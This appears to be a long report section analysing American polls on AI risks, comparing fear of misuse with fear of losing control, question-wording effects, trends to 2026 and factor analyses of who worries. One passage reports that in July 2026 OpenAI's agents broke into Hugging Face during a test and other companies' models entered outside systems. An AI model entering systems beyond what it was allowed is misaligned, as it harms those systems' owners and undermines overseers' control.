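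Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also chose the 20 harms and used its write-up to promote its own policy proposals. People who use AI at work every day worry less about job loss than people who never use it (54% against 70%), a finding that suits the company. Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may calm people, but people who feel secure in their jobs may be more willing to try AI. Anthropic also published the finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate fear of job loss, and YouGov did the fieldwork, so the broad ranking is probably sound.

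Another poll from the same winter found a different top concern. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), a reposted news article, describes a survey of more than 3,000 Americans that the polling company JL Partners conducted for the *Daily Mail* between December 2025 and February 2026. Falling for AI-enabled fraud was among the top three concerns of 37%, ahead of inaccurate information from chatbots (32%), surveillance (28%) and the loss of human creativity (24%). The article gives no figure for job loss or for AI escaping human control. Either JL Partners didn't offer those options or the article omitted the results. If job loss wasn't an option, the survey can't show whether Americans worry more about fraud than about losing jobs.

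| Survey | How people answered | Most common worry | Job loss | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Own words, if they rated AI's risks high | Weaker human abilities and connections, 27% | 9% | 11%, without deepfakes | 17%, with weak regulation |
| Civiqs, April–August 2025 | Own words, one category each | Mistakes and false information, 21% | 9% | 14%, without deepfakes | 8% |
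| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Flagged any of 20 harms | Job loss, 64% | 64% | Under 50% for criminal use | 27% |
| JL Partners, December 2025–February 2026 | Top three concerns | Fraud, 37% | No figure | 37% for fraud | No figure |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. Anthropic's survey let people flag all 20 harms and counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale as worried. A widespread but mild worry can therefore get a high percentage, whereas in a top-three question it would rank below a worry that fewer people hold more strongly. Some of the 64% counted as worried about jobs in Anthropic's survey may be only slightly worried, and they might well have chosen fraud if they had been limited to three concerns.

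Adding an option to a poll can also change which worry ranks first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts, and 21% named job loss. The Pew and Civiqs results have no category for electricity, although both have one for the environment, which got 2% each time. Many people evidently care about their electricity bill but don't think of it as a danger of AI until a pollster lists it.

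### Worries that belong to neither fear

Open-ended answers are the best guide to how much everyday worry about AI concerns something other than misuse or loss of control, because respondents aren't limited to a pollster's list. Civiqs put each person in only one category, so the categories can be added up. Malicious use and autonomous AI total 22%, leaving 78% for everything else. Counting deepfakes as misuse and weak regulation as loss of control would still leave 58%. That figure is probably a little high, because some of the answers about false information concerned people who spread it on purpose.

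The Pew Research Center figures are similar but less exact, because answers could fall into several categories. Among people who wrote something, at least three quarters mentioned neither AI being used for bad purposes nor AI taking over. If deepfakes, misinformation and every answer about control also count as these fears, the share who mentioned neither fear could be as low as just under half.

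Between half and three quarters of the worries people volunteer are about neither misuse nor loss of control. Most of these are about systemic risk, such as effects on work or children who stop thinking for themselves, or about reliability, such as chatbots that make things up.

People who worry about jobs and daily life may still blame somebody. One respondent, whose answer Civiqs filed under job loss, wrote that AI wasn't frightening but that "capitalists who want to replace workers with it" were. An employer who cuts staff to save money isn't misusing AI by the definition used here, since the aim is profit and the harm is a side effect. That respondent might disagree, and if a poll offered "companies using AI against ordinary people" as an option, many worries about jobs could be counted as fear of misuse.

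## How many people fear losing control of AI, and is the number rising?

Published estimates of how many Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity range from 4% to more than 70%. The lowest comes from an April 2023 online poll in which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimated that 4% of US adults would pick AI and 42% would pick nuclear war. One of the highest comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a national poll released on 30 September. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

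Most of the gap between the two polls comes from the questions they asked, though some people probably did become more worried in the more than three years between them. In 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation of advanced AI, found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, so a pollster could get 4% or 76% in the same year.

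### Why the figures differ so much

The same person can appear worried about AI in one poll but not in another without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that nuclear war will eventually end humanity and a 10% chance that AI will. Rethink Priorities asks only for the most likely cause, so she picks nuclear war and her fear of AI isn't recorded. Quinnipiac asks whether she is concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival, and she says yes, as most people would if they believed in a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

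More people cite AI when they can choose more than one danger. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to select up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 16% included robots or AI, and 55% included nuclear war. In April 2023, YouGov had Americans rate nine possible causes separately, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Across the different question formats, AI's percentage ranged from 4% to 44% and was always lower than that for nuclear war.

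The time horizon also affects the answers. Rethink Priorities asked the same people how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. It estimated that 9% of adults thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The YouGov question that produced the 44% figure set no time limit. The answer scales differed as well. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" for people with small doubts, some of whom might have chosen "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll.

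In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), only two points more than the share who thought it likely, which is a smaller gap than one would expect. The two questions listed the nine threats in a slightly different order, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

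Neither question measures how much people worry from day to day. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The gap may exist because people doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk, or because they formed the opinion only when the pollster asked. Rethink Priorities raises the second possibility, warning that surveys on such an unfamiliar topic may pick up "pseudo-opinions".

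People might also hide a fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who held the view themselves. That could mean that a few people were hiding their view, or just that people are bad at guessing what others think, but either way the guesses are far below 73%.

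Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of its high figure. YouGov asked about concern that AI *will* end the human race. Quinnipiac's question combines "could" with "potentially" and asks about a threat to human survival, which is a weaker outcome than extinction. A respondent could think disaster very unlikely and still say she is at least somewhat concerned.

The headline figure from a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity depends on which answers are counted. Public First conducted the poll online among 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September 2026. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines three groups reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026): 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity,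 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Counting only people who saw a significant risk or worse would have given 37%.

The title of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the data, because someone who sees a moderate risk may not be terrified of it. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The four groups add up to 85%, so the other 15% presumably didn't know.

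Undecided respondents also affect comparisons between polls. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 13% were not sure, while 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave neither a concerned nor an unconcerned answer. Leaving these people out would raise YouGov's figure from 46% to about 53% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to about 74%. The gap between the polls would shrink from 27 points to 21, so the "not sure" option explains some of the difference but not most of it.

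The best-known early figure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, in which 61% of US adults said AI could threaten civilisation, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially on subjects they have barely thought about, and this may have inflated the 61%. A pollster could check by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that humanity can keep AI safely under control.

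The way a pollster describes AI can also change people's answers. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 41% of Americans expected it to do more harm than good, while 9% expected more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 31% expected more harm and 48% expected more good. It suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine hostile machines. However, Rethink Priorities also gave respondents a finer scale, and the two samples came from different places.

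Sponsors choose the questions and decide which results to publicise, but their interests explain less about these polls than one might expect. Rethink Priorities has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity, yet it published the lowest figure. The AI Policy Institute has an obvious interest in public alarm, but its latest poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each and tried several items in more than one wording. These methods help counter respondents' tendency to agree, although they applied to questions about policies, not fears.

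| What respondents thought or feared | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the single likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
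| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | *The Argument*, May–June 2026 (voters) | 27% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% |

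Five of the nine results come from a single month, April 2023, and they run from 4% to 46%.

### How many fear that AI will take control?

Polls about extinction also count people who fear misuse. Between 28 February and 2 March 2026, Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters a question closer to loss of control. Its report, *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, says 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned.

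These answer options don't include the "somewhat concerned" that Quinnipiac and YouGov offered. Voters who were a little uneasy had to choose between "very" and "not very", and it is unknown which most of them chose. If most chose "not very", the share of voters with at least some concern could be well above 52%. The figure exaggerates how strongly people feel if most chose "very".

Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked adults to choose between the two fears, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. This agrees with the CBS News poll from the same month, in which more people worried about misuse than about AI acting alone. "Harm to humanity" sounds more serious than the unspecified harm in the CBS News questions, so misuse seems to remain the more common fear when the harm described is somewhat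 greater. Many respondents may still have imagined something short of catastrophe, though.

The 73% figure is a poor measure of how many people fear losing control of AI. Since 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 52% were more concerned about human users than about autonomous agents, at least 25% must belong to both groups. Those people may also fear rogue AI, but human users concern them more.

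When pollsters ask about AI taking control, about half of American voters say they are strongly concerned. About a third of adults fear autonomous AI more than human misuse of AI. Far fewer people bring up AI taking control themselves. In Pew's open-ended question of June 2025, only 9% of people who rated AI's risks high wrote about it.

### How to draw a false trend

Fear of AI can appear to be rising or falling, depending on which polls one compares. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. About 12% expected that machines able to do nearly all human work would turn out extremely badly, possibly causing human extinction. Comparing that figure with the 61% from Reuters and Ipsos in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 makes fear of AI seem to have grown sixfold in eight years.

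Selected polls can just as easily show fear of AI falling, even when Ipsos conducted all of them. The figures in both the rising and falling series are correct, but the trends mostly reflect changes in question wording. The falling series starts with the same 61% in May 2023, continues with the 58% who feared for the future of humankind in August 2025, and ends with the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in October 2026. Read as a trend, these figures would suggest that fear almost halved during the years when AI advanced fastest.

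In March 2026 YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race on Earth. A closely similar question about AI got 46% in April 2023, but the five-point difference may not mean that fear of AI fell. Because AI is a technology, anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should give the same answer about technology in general. If respondents were consistent, the 2026 figure would be at least as high as a figure for AI taken at the same time. Either fear of AI had fallen below its 2023 level, or people worry more readily when a specific technology is named.

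Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45% chance on average, the joint lowest of 15 global risks. This figure can't be compared with YouGov's 46% because it is the average probability people assigned, not the share of people who were afraid.

### What repeated questions show

To measure a trend, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question in the same way over time, and few have done this for long. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, and that most surveys capture opinion at only one point in time.

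YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the most useful series on existential risk, and it suggests that this fear faded in the two years after ChatGPT became famous. The share who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in November (YouGov, 2023), though chance may explain part of that small fall. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a clearly lower figure of 36% from a survey of 1,110 US adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, which seems to have asked the same question.

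Concern has since risen again, at least on the political left. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, and barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up a little over a quarter of adults, and moderates were as concerned as in 2023, the national figure would have risen by about five points, to roughly half. A shift among moderates could easily change this rough estimate, but a modest rise since 2023 looks more likely than a surge.

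British data go back further. Since 2016 YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and in the first year 5% included robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden rise after six years of tracking and links it to ChatGPT and experts' warnings about extinction. Americans' concern jumped at about the same time, though on a much milder question. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

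Answers to other repeated survey questions became more negative after 2024. YouGov found that 34% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society in December 2024, 40% in the next round, and 46% by the spring of 2026, when it surveyed 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026). In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Gallup notes that this reversed two years of improving attitudes.

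Pew's flat trend and these rising ones can both be right. More than a third of people choose Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and someone can become much more worried and still choose it. Pew's average also hides a ten-point rise in concern among Democrats and a ten-point fall among Republicans between 2023 and 2026.

At least one measure of fear has fallen. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when voters described their feelings about AI in their own words, 16% said they were afraid or called AI dangerous in 2023, and 10% did in a later poll. The share expressing caution or distrust rose from 8% to 12% over the same period. Only 1% mentioned fears from science fiction. Some voters may have moved from alarm to wariness as AI became familiar.

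| Repeated question, US adults | Up to June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | Not asked |
| AI will have negative effects on society (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 40% (2025), 46% (spring 2026) | No figure |
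| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |

Only the first of these questions concerns existential risk, and none is specifically about loss of control. People can expect AI to harm society because they think it will take jobs, and that may explain most of the rise in 2025 and 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year.

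### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and other AI companies later disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during testing. According to Landymore, a researcher left Anthropic in early September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the call.

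This news was as likely as any to raise fear of losing control of AI in particular, partly because the warnings came from the people who build the systems. Public First began interviewing for Politico within days of Amodei's essay, and Quinnipiac and CBS News published their polls later that month. All three polls found widespread fear. But they can't show whether the news raised that fear without earlier polls that asked the same questions, and there seem to be none for the most striking results.

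Much of the public's unease predates the break-ins. The Fox News poll that found 52% strongly concerned about AI taking control dates from about four months earlier. YouGov's 46% figure on harm to society and the rise in Quinnipiac's figures also came before the break-ins. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in mid-March 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

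Quinnipiac repeated that question in September, after the break-ins and the warnings, and got 53%. The two-point difference from March is smaller than the March poll's margin of error alone, which was 3.3 points. This is the best before-and-after comparison available, and it shows no effect. However, the question is about daily life, and someone who uses a chatbot to write invoices could be badly shaken by the news from Hugging Face and still think AI does them more good than harm.

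Liberals' concern that AI could cause human extinction may well have started rising before the summer's break-ins, although YouGov didn't measure the increase until September. Pew found that the share of liberal Democrats more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, before the break-ins. That 18-point rise is close to the 19-point rise YouGov found among liberals on human extinction. The comparison is rough, because the two polls asked different questions and not every liberal is a Democrat.

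There are also some signs of a quick reaction. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared the same month, after a week of warnings about the technology. A rise within weeks would be hard to explain by a slow change in mood, but the added worry might be about jobs or AI companies rather than about losing control of AI, and it might not last.

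No published data separate the effect of these events on fear of losing control from the rise that was already under way. Researchers could separate the two by interviewing the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) runs a suitable panel. In June and July 2026 it interviewed 1,320 US adults about AI, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the previous round, in February and March. The later round ended on 19 July, before the September warnings. If the next round repeated an earlier question on loss of control, researchers could see who had changed their minds and whether those people had heard about the break-ins.

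## Are the two fears held by different people?

When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose between the two fears, about half picked misuse and a third picked autonomous AI. Because the question allowed only one answer, the responses would be divided even if everybody feared both dangers and feared one only slightly more. The results therefore don't show that different people hold the two fears.

If different people hold the two fears, someone who fears AI scams should be less likely than average to fear an AI takeover. If people differ mainly in how much they worry about AI in general, that person should be more likely than average to fear a takeover, as well as job loss and deepfakes. Poll averages could be the same in either case, so researchers have to look at how each respondent answered several questions.

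### One general worry

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together, from −1 (people who are high on one are low on the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In factor analysis, researchers use the correlations between every pair of questions to look for a few underlying attitudes, called factors, that could have produced them. For example, if pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry and fractions too, it is simpler to say that some pupils are good at maths than to describe every pair of topics. The analysis also estimates how much of the variation in people's answers each factor accounts for.

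Travis M. analyzed how the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study correlate with one another. All 120 correlations between pairs of concerns were positive, averaging 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variation. This is evidence against the idea of two camps, since at least some correlations should be negative if different people held the two fears.

The two results sound like separate pieces of evidence, but they are nearly the same fact. If *k* questions all correlate equally at *r*, the first factor's share of the variation is

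$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}=\frac{1+15\times 0.48}{16}\approx 0.51$$

So anyone who knew the average correlation could have predicted the 50%.

A correlation of 0.48 still leaves many people with one fear and not the other. If two worries jointly follow a bell curve, the share of people above the median on one who are also above it on the other is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which comes to about 66%. It would be 50% if the worries were unrelated. Ratings on a five-point scale only roughly follow a bell curve, but the lesson holds: about a third of the people who worry more than most about one danger worry less than most about another.

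The 0.48 is also an average, so some pairs must be lower. Travis M. reports that every correlation was significant at p < 0.002, which with 403 people means that even the weakest was at least about 0.15. At 0.15, the 66% would drop to 55%.

A large first factor doesn't rule out two distinct fears, either. In a survey with eight questions about misuse and eight about loss of control, each question might correlate at 0.6 with the others about the same danger and at 0.375 with those about the other (invented figures). The average correlation would again be 0.48, and the first factor would again explain 51% of the variance. The only sign of two fears would be a second factor that explains about 14%, compared with about 3% if all the correlations were equal. Travis M. describes the first factor as far larger than the rest, which would be true in both cases.

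The Clearer Thinking list was unlikely to reveal a separate fear of losing control anyway, because at most two or three of its 16 items concern AI gaining power. A factor appears when several items share something the others lack.

Other surveys have found correlations of about the same size. Palm and colleagues combined their eight concerns, including fake photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, phone scams and robots becoming conscious, into one scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, and it implies an average correlation of roughly

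$$\frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies about 0.46.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Four of their questions covered job losses, political parties manipulating voters, losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions, and existential threats from unchecked AI. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions go together, was 0.81 for these four in the United States and ranged from 0.71 in Taiwan to 0.82 in France. These values imply average correlations between the questions of 0.52 in the United States, 0.38 in Taiwan and 0.53 in France. Such figures would be unlikely if people who feared voter manipulation tended not to fear an existential threat.

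### A habit of giving high ratings

Some people pick high numbers on any questionnaire. If respondents differ in this habit, all their answers will correlate, whatever the questions are about. One result in the Clearer Thinking study gives reason to suspect this: concern that AI systems might suffer correlated positively with all 15 other concerns, including scams. Worrying about AI suffering has no obvious connection with worrying about scams, though someone who takes AI very seriously might do both.

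The nine-country survey happens to include some evidence that people agree too readily. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests and that the use of military force is never justified, which are nearly opposite statements. Americans averaged 5.04 on the first, so they would have averaged 2.96 on the second if they had treated it as the exact opposite. They averaged 3.70, which is 0.74 points higher. In Taiwan the excess was 1.87 points. A few respondents may believe that war can be necessary and still never justified, but probably not enough to explain these differences. All four questions about AI's risks were worded so that a worried person would agree, so the same readiness to agree would have raised those scores.

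Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. A habit of giving high numbers to everything might also help to explain the result, although the analysis controlled for several other ratings, including perceived benefits, which should have removed part of that habit's effect.

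Most of the correlation is probably real, even if the habit adds to it. If the habit accounts for a given share of the variation in every answer, it adds that share to every correlation. If that share were 15%, removing the habit would lower the average correlation in the Clearer Thinking study from 0.48 to about 0.39, and the 66% to about 63%. To produce the whole pattern, the habit would have to account for 48% of the variation in every answer, which seems too much for a habit in how people fill in forms. Careless answering has the opposite effect, because random errors make related worries look less related than they are.

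In the Clearer Thinking experiment, longer descriptions of the dangers did not significantly change the ratings, which fits either explanation. If people judged each danger on its details, the longer descriptions might have been expected to matter more. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had stable views, may have been too worried for their ratings to rise much, or may have answered according to their values. But someone who gives high ratings out of habit would also give the same ratings after reading a longer description.

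Pollsters' standard remedy for respondents' readiness to agree is to word half the statements so that a worried person disagrees, for example "People will always be able to switch off an AI system that goes wrong." If fear of misuse and fear of losing control still correlated at 0.48 with such statements included, readiness to agree could not be the main reason for the correlation.

### Looking for separate fears

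*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) found distinct but highly correlated attitudes to four things AI might do: recognise something, predict it, recommend an action or make the decision itself. It surveyed 891 people in Germany in autumn 2019. Each participant considered AI in one setting (granting loans, hiring staff or treating diseases) and rated how threatening they found each of the four functions there. A four-factor structure fitted well in a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a structure chosen in advance fits the answers.

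People felt especially threatened by AI that makes the decision itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the threat from an AI that recommends a medical treatment at 2.30 on average, and the threat from one that decides on the treatment at 4.02. Kieslich and colleagues hypothesize that people dislike losing their autonomy. The sample was far from typical, since 82% of respondents had Germany's highest school-leaving certificate.

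The Clearer Thinking study found one dominant factor and the German study found four, probably in large part because of how the researchers worded their questions. Kieslich and colleagues measured each function with three near-synonyms, such as an AI that could "recommend", "propose" or "suggest" an action. Anyone who gives one of these a 4 will probably give the others a 4 as well, so the three almost have to form a factor. Clearer Thinking asked about each danger only once, so a separate factor for any one danger was unlikely. Neither study tests whether fear of misuse is separate from fear of losing control. None of the German items mentions anyone who means harm, and an AI that decides on loans as its owner intended is not out of control. A proper test would need several differently worded questions about each fear.

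*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorts people instead of questions. It uses latent class analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, on data from 5,255 US adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. Three others covered trust in AI, its regulation, and whether people felt more excited or concerned about it.

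If the public had divided into camps, one group might have been very worried about impersonation and stolen data but relaxed about everything else. No such group appeared. The researchers settled on four:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on all six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
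| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No single answer, but often low concern |

Rafe and colleagues argue that these groups are different kinds of people and not points on a single line from calm to alarmed, but the table looks a lot like a single line. Latent class analysis always returns groups, so if people vary along one line, it will cut that line into pieces. The fit also kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, although the gains shrank after four. One would expect this continued improvement if the boundaries were somewhat arbitrary.

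The case for using more than one scale is stronger on trust. The Moderate Skeptics were less concerned than the Extreme Alarm group but had a lower opinion of how well AI drives compared with humans. So a single scale can't capture attitudes to AI as a whole, even if it mostly captures the six worries. Since none of the six was about AI escaping human control, the study can't show whether that fear would have followed the others.

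The most alarmed group also rated speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and three other traffic hazards as worse problems than any other group did. These questions used a different answer scale, so a habit of picking one particular number can't explain the link, though a habit of giving strong answers could. Some of what looks like a general fear of AI may therefore be a general tendency to see danger. Consistent with this, an earlier study by Sindermann and colleagues linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry, among both Chinese and German participants.

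Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of doomsday makes people forget the damage AI already does. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job loss, so the experiments only partly tested fear of misuse. The result still counts against the idea that people must worry less about one danger to worry more about another.

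### Who worries more?

Three American surveys give effect sizes for traits linked to general worry about AI. Travis M. and Palm and colleagues estimated how many points each trait adds to a person's average concern, holding other traits constant. Rafe and colleagues reported odds ratios, which compare people's odds of belonging to a given group instead of the Concerned Pragmatists. An odds ratio of 2 means double the odds, and 1 means no difference.

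| Trait | Travis M., October 2025 (scale 0–4) | Palm and colleagues, May 2024 (scale 1–7) | Rafe and colleagues, August 2024 (odds ratios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women +0.25 | Women +0.27 | Men 1.96 for the least worried group |
| Age | No significant effect | No figure | Over-65s 0.49 for the least worried group, 0.70 for the most worried |
| Politics | No significant effect | No significant effect | Republicans 1.20 for the most worried group, but 0.90 per step towards conservatism |
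| Religion or spirituality | Spirituality +0.12 per step, religiosity not significant | Religiosity +0.08 per step | Not included |
| Race | Not included | No significant effect for white respondents | Black respondents 1.40 for the most worried group |
| Knowledge or use of AI | Knowledge not significant | Users of AI writing tools −0.26 | Not included |

Women worry more than men in all three surveys, but the gap is only about 5% of the scale's length in the two that measured it in points. In the Pew data, most of the gap comes from men being overrepresented in the small group that worries least. Older people were less likely to be at either extreme, which may be why a linear analysis finds no effect of age.

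The effects of party and ideology in the Pew data largely cancel out. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats with the same ideology to be extremely alarmed, and conservatives were slightly less likely than liberals in the same party. Multiplying the odds ratios gives a conservative Republican almost the same odds of extreme alarm as a liberal Democrat (1.20 × 0.90² ≈ 0.97). This pattern may be out of date, because all three surveys took place in 2024 or 2025, and by 2026 Democrats had become more concerned than Republicans about AI in daily life.

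Together, 12 of these traits accounted for only 8% of the variation in average concern in the Clearer Thinking study, and chance alone would produce about 3% with that many traits and so few people. General beliefs about science and technology seem to matter more. In Palm and colleagues' survey, people who most strongly believed that science creates new problems scored about one point higher than those who most strongly believed that it overcomes them, with other traits held constant. That difference is nearly four times the gap between women and men.

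### Who has one fear in particular?

A trait distinguishes people who fear loss of control more than misuse only if it correlates noticeably more with one fear than with the other. A trait that goes with general worry will correlate a little with every concern. Travis M. looked for correlations stronger than 0.15 between each concern and each trait, and found none for misinformation, scams or authoritarian control, the three leading kinds of misuse.

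Spirituality did pass that threshold for superintelligence (0.20) and for autonomous weapons (0.25). More spiritual people are the closest the data come to a distinct group that fears losing control, but the link is weak. At a correlation of 0.20, about 56% of people who are more spiritual than the median would also be more worried than the median about superintelligence. Spirituality also correlated with concern about relationships with AI (0.21) and about AI suffering (0.16), so the link may reflect what people think a mind is more than who they think controls the machines. The contrast with scams might even be due to chance. In a sample of this size, two such correlations must differ by about 0.10 to be significantly different, and the correlation between spirituality and concern about scams could be as high as 0.15.

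Conservatives were less worried about AI causing inequality (−0.22) and about biased decisions (−0.16), but politics made no notable difference to the other 14 concerns. Left and right already disagree about inequality and discrimination, and this seems to carry over to AI.

Message testing has found no demographic group that responds especially strongly to existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people "across all demographics", while jobs and children were the strongest. But people can fear something without wanting to campaign about it, and a fearful minority spread evenly across ages and sexes wouldn't show up in a demographic breakdown.

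Which of the two fears people hold may be linked more closely to their knowledge of AI than to demographics, at least among specialists. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios. The experts generally saw lower risks and greater benefits, but the two groups gave similar assessments of criminal use of AI. They differed over AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions. Expertise may therefore go with less worry about handing decisions to machines, but not with less worry about criminal use of AI.

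It is unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people calmer about it. People who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. In the Clearer Thinking study, self-rated knowledge had almost no relation to average concern (a correlation of −0.06), but the sample included too few experts to show whether expertise makes a difference.

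## How have Elon Musk and Bill Gates described the danger?

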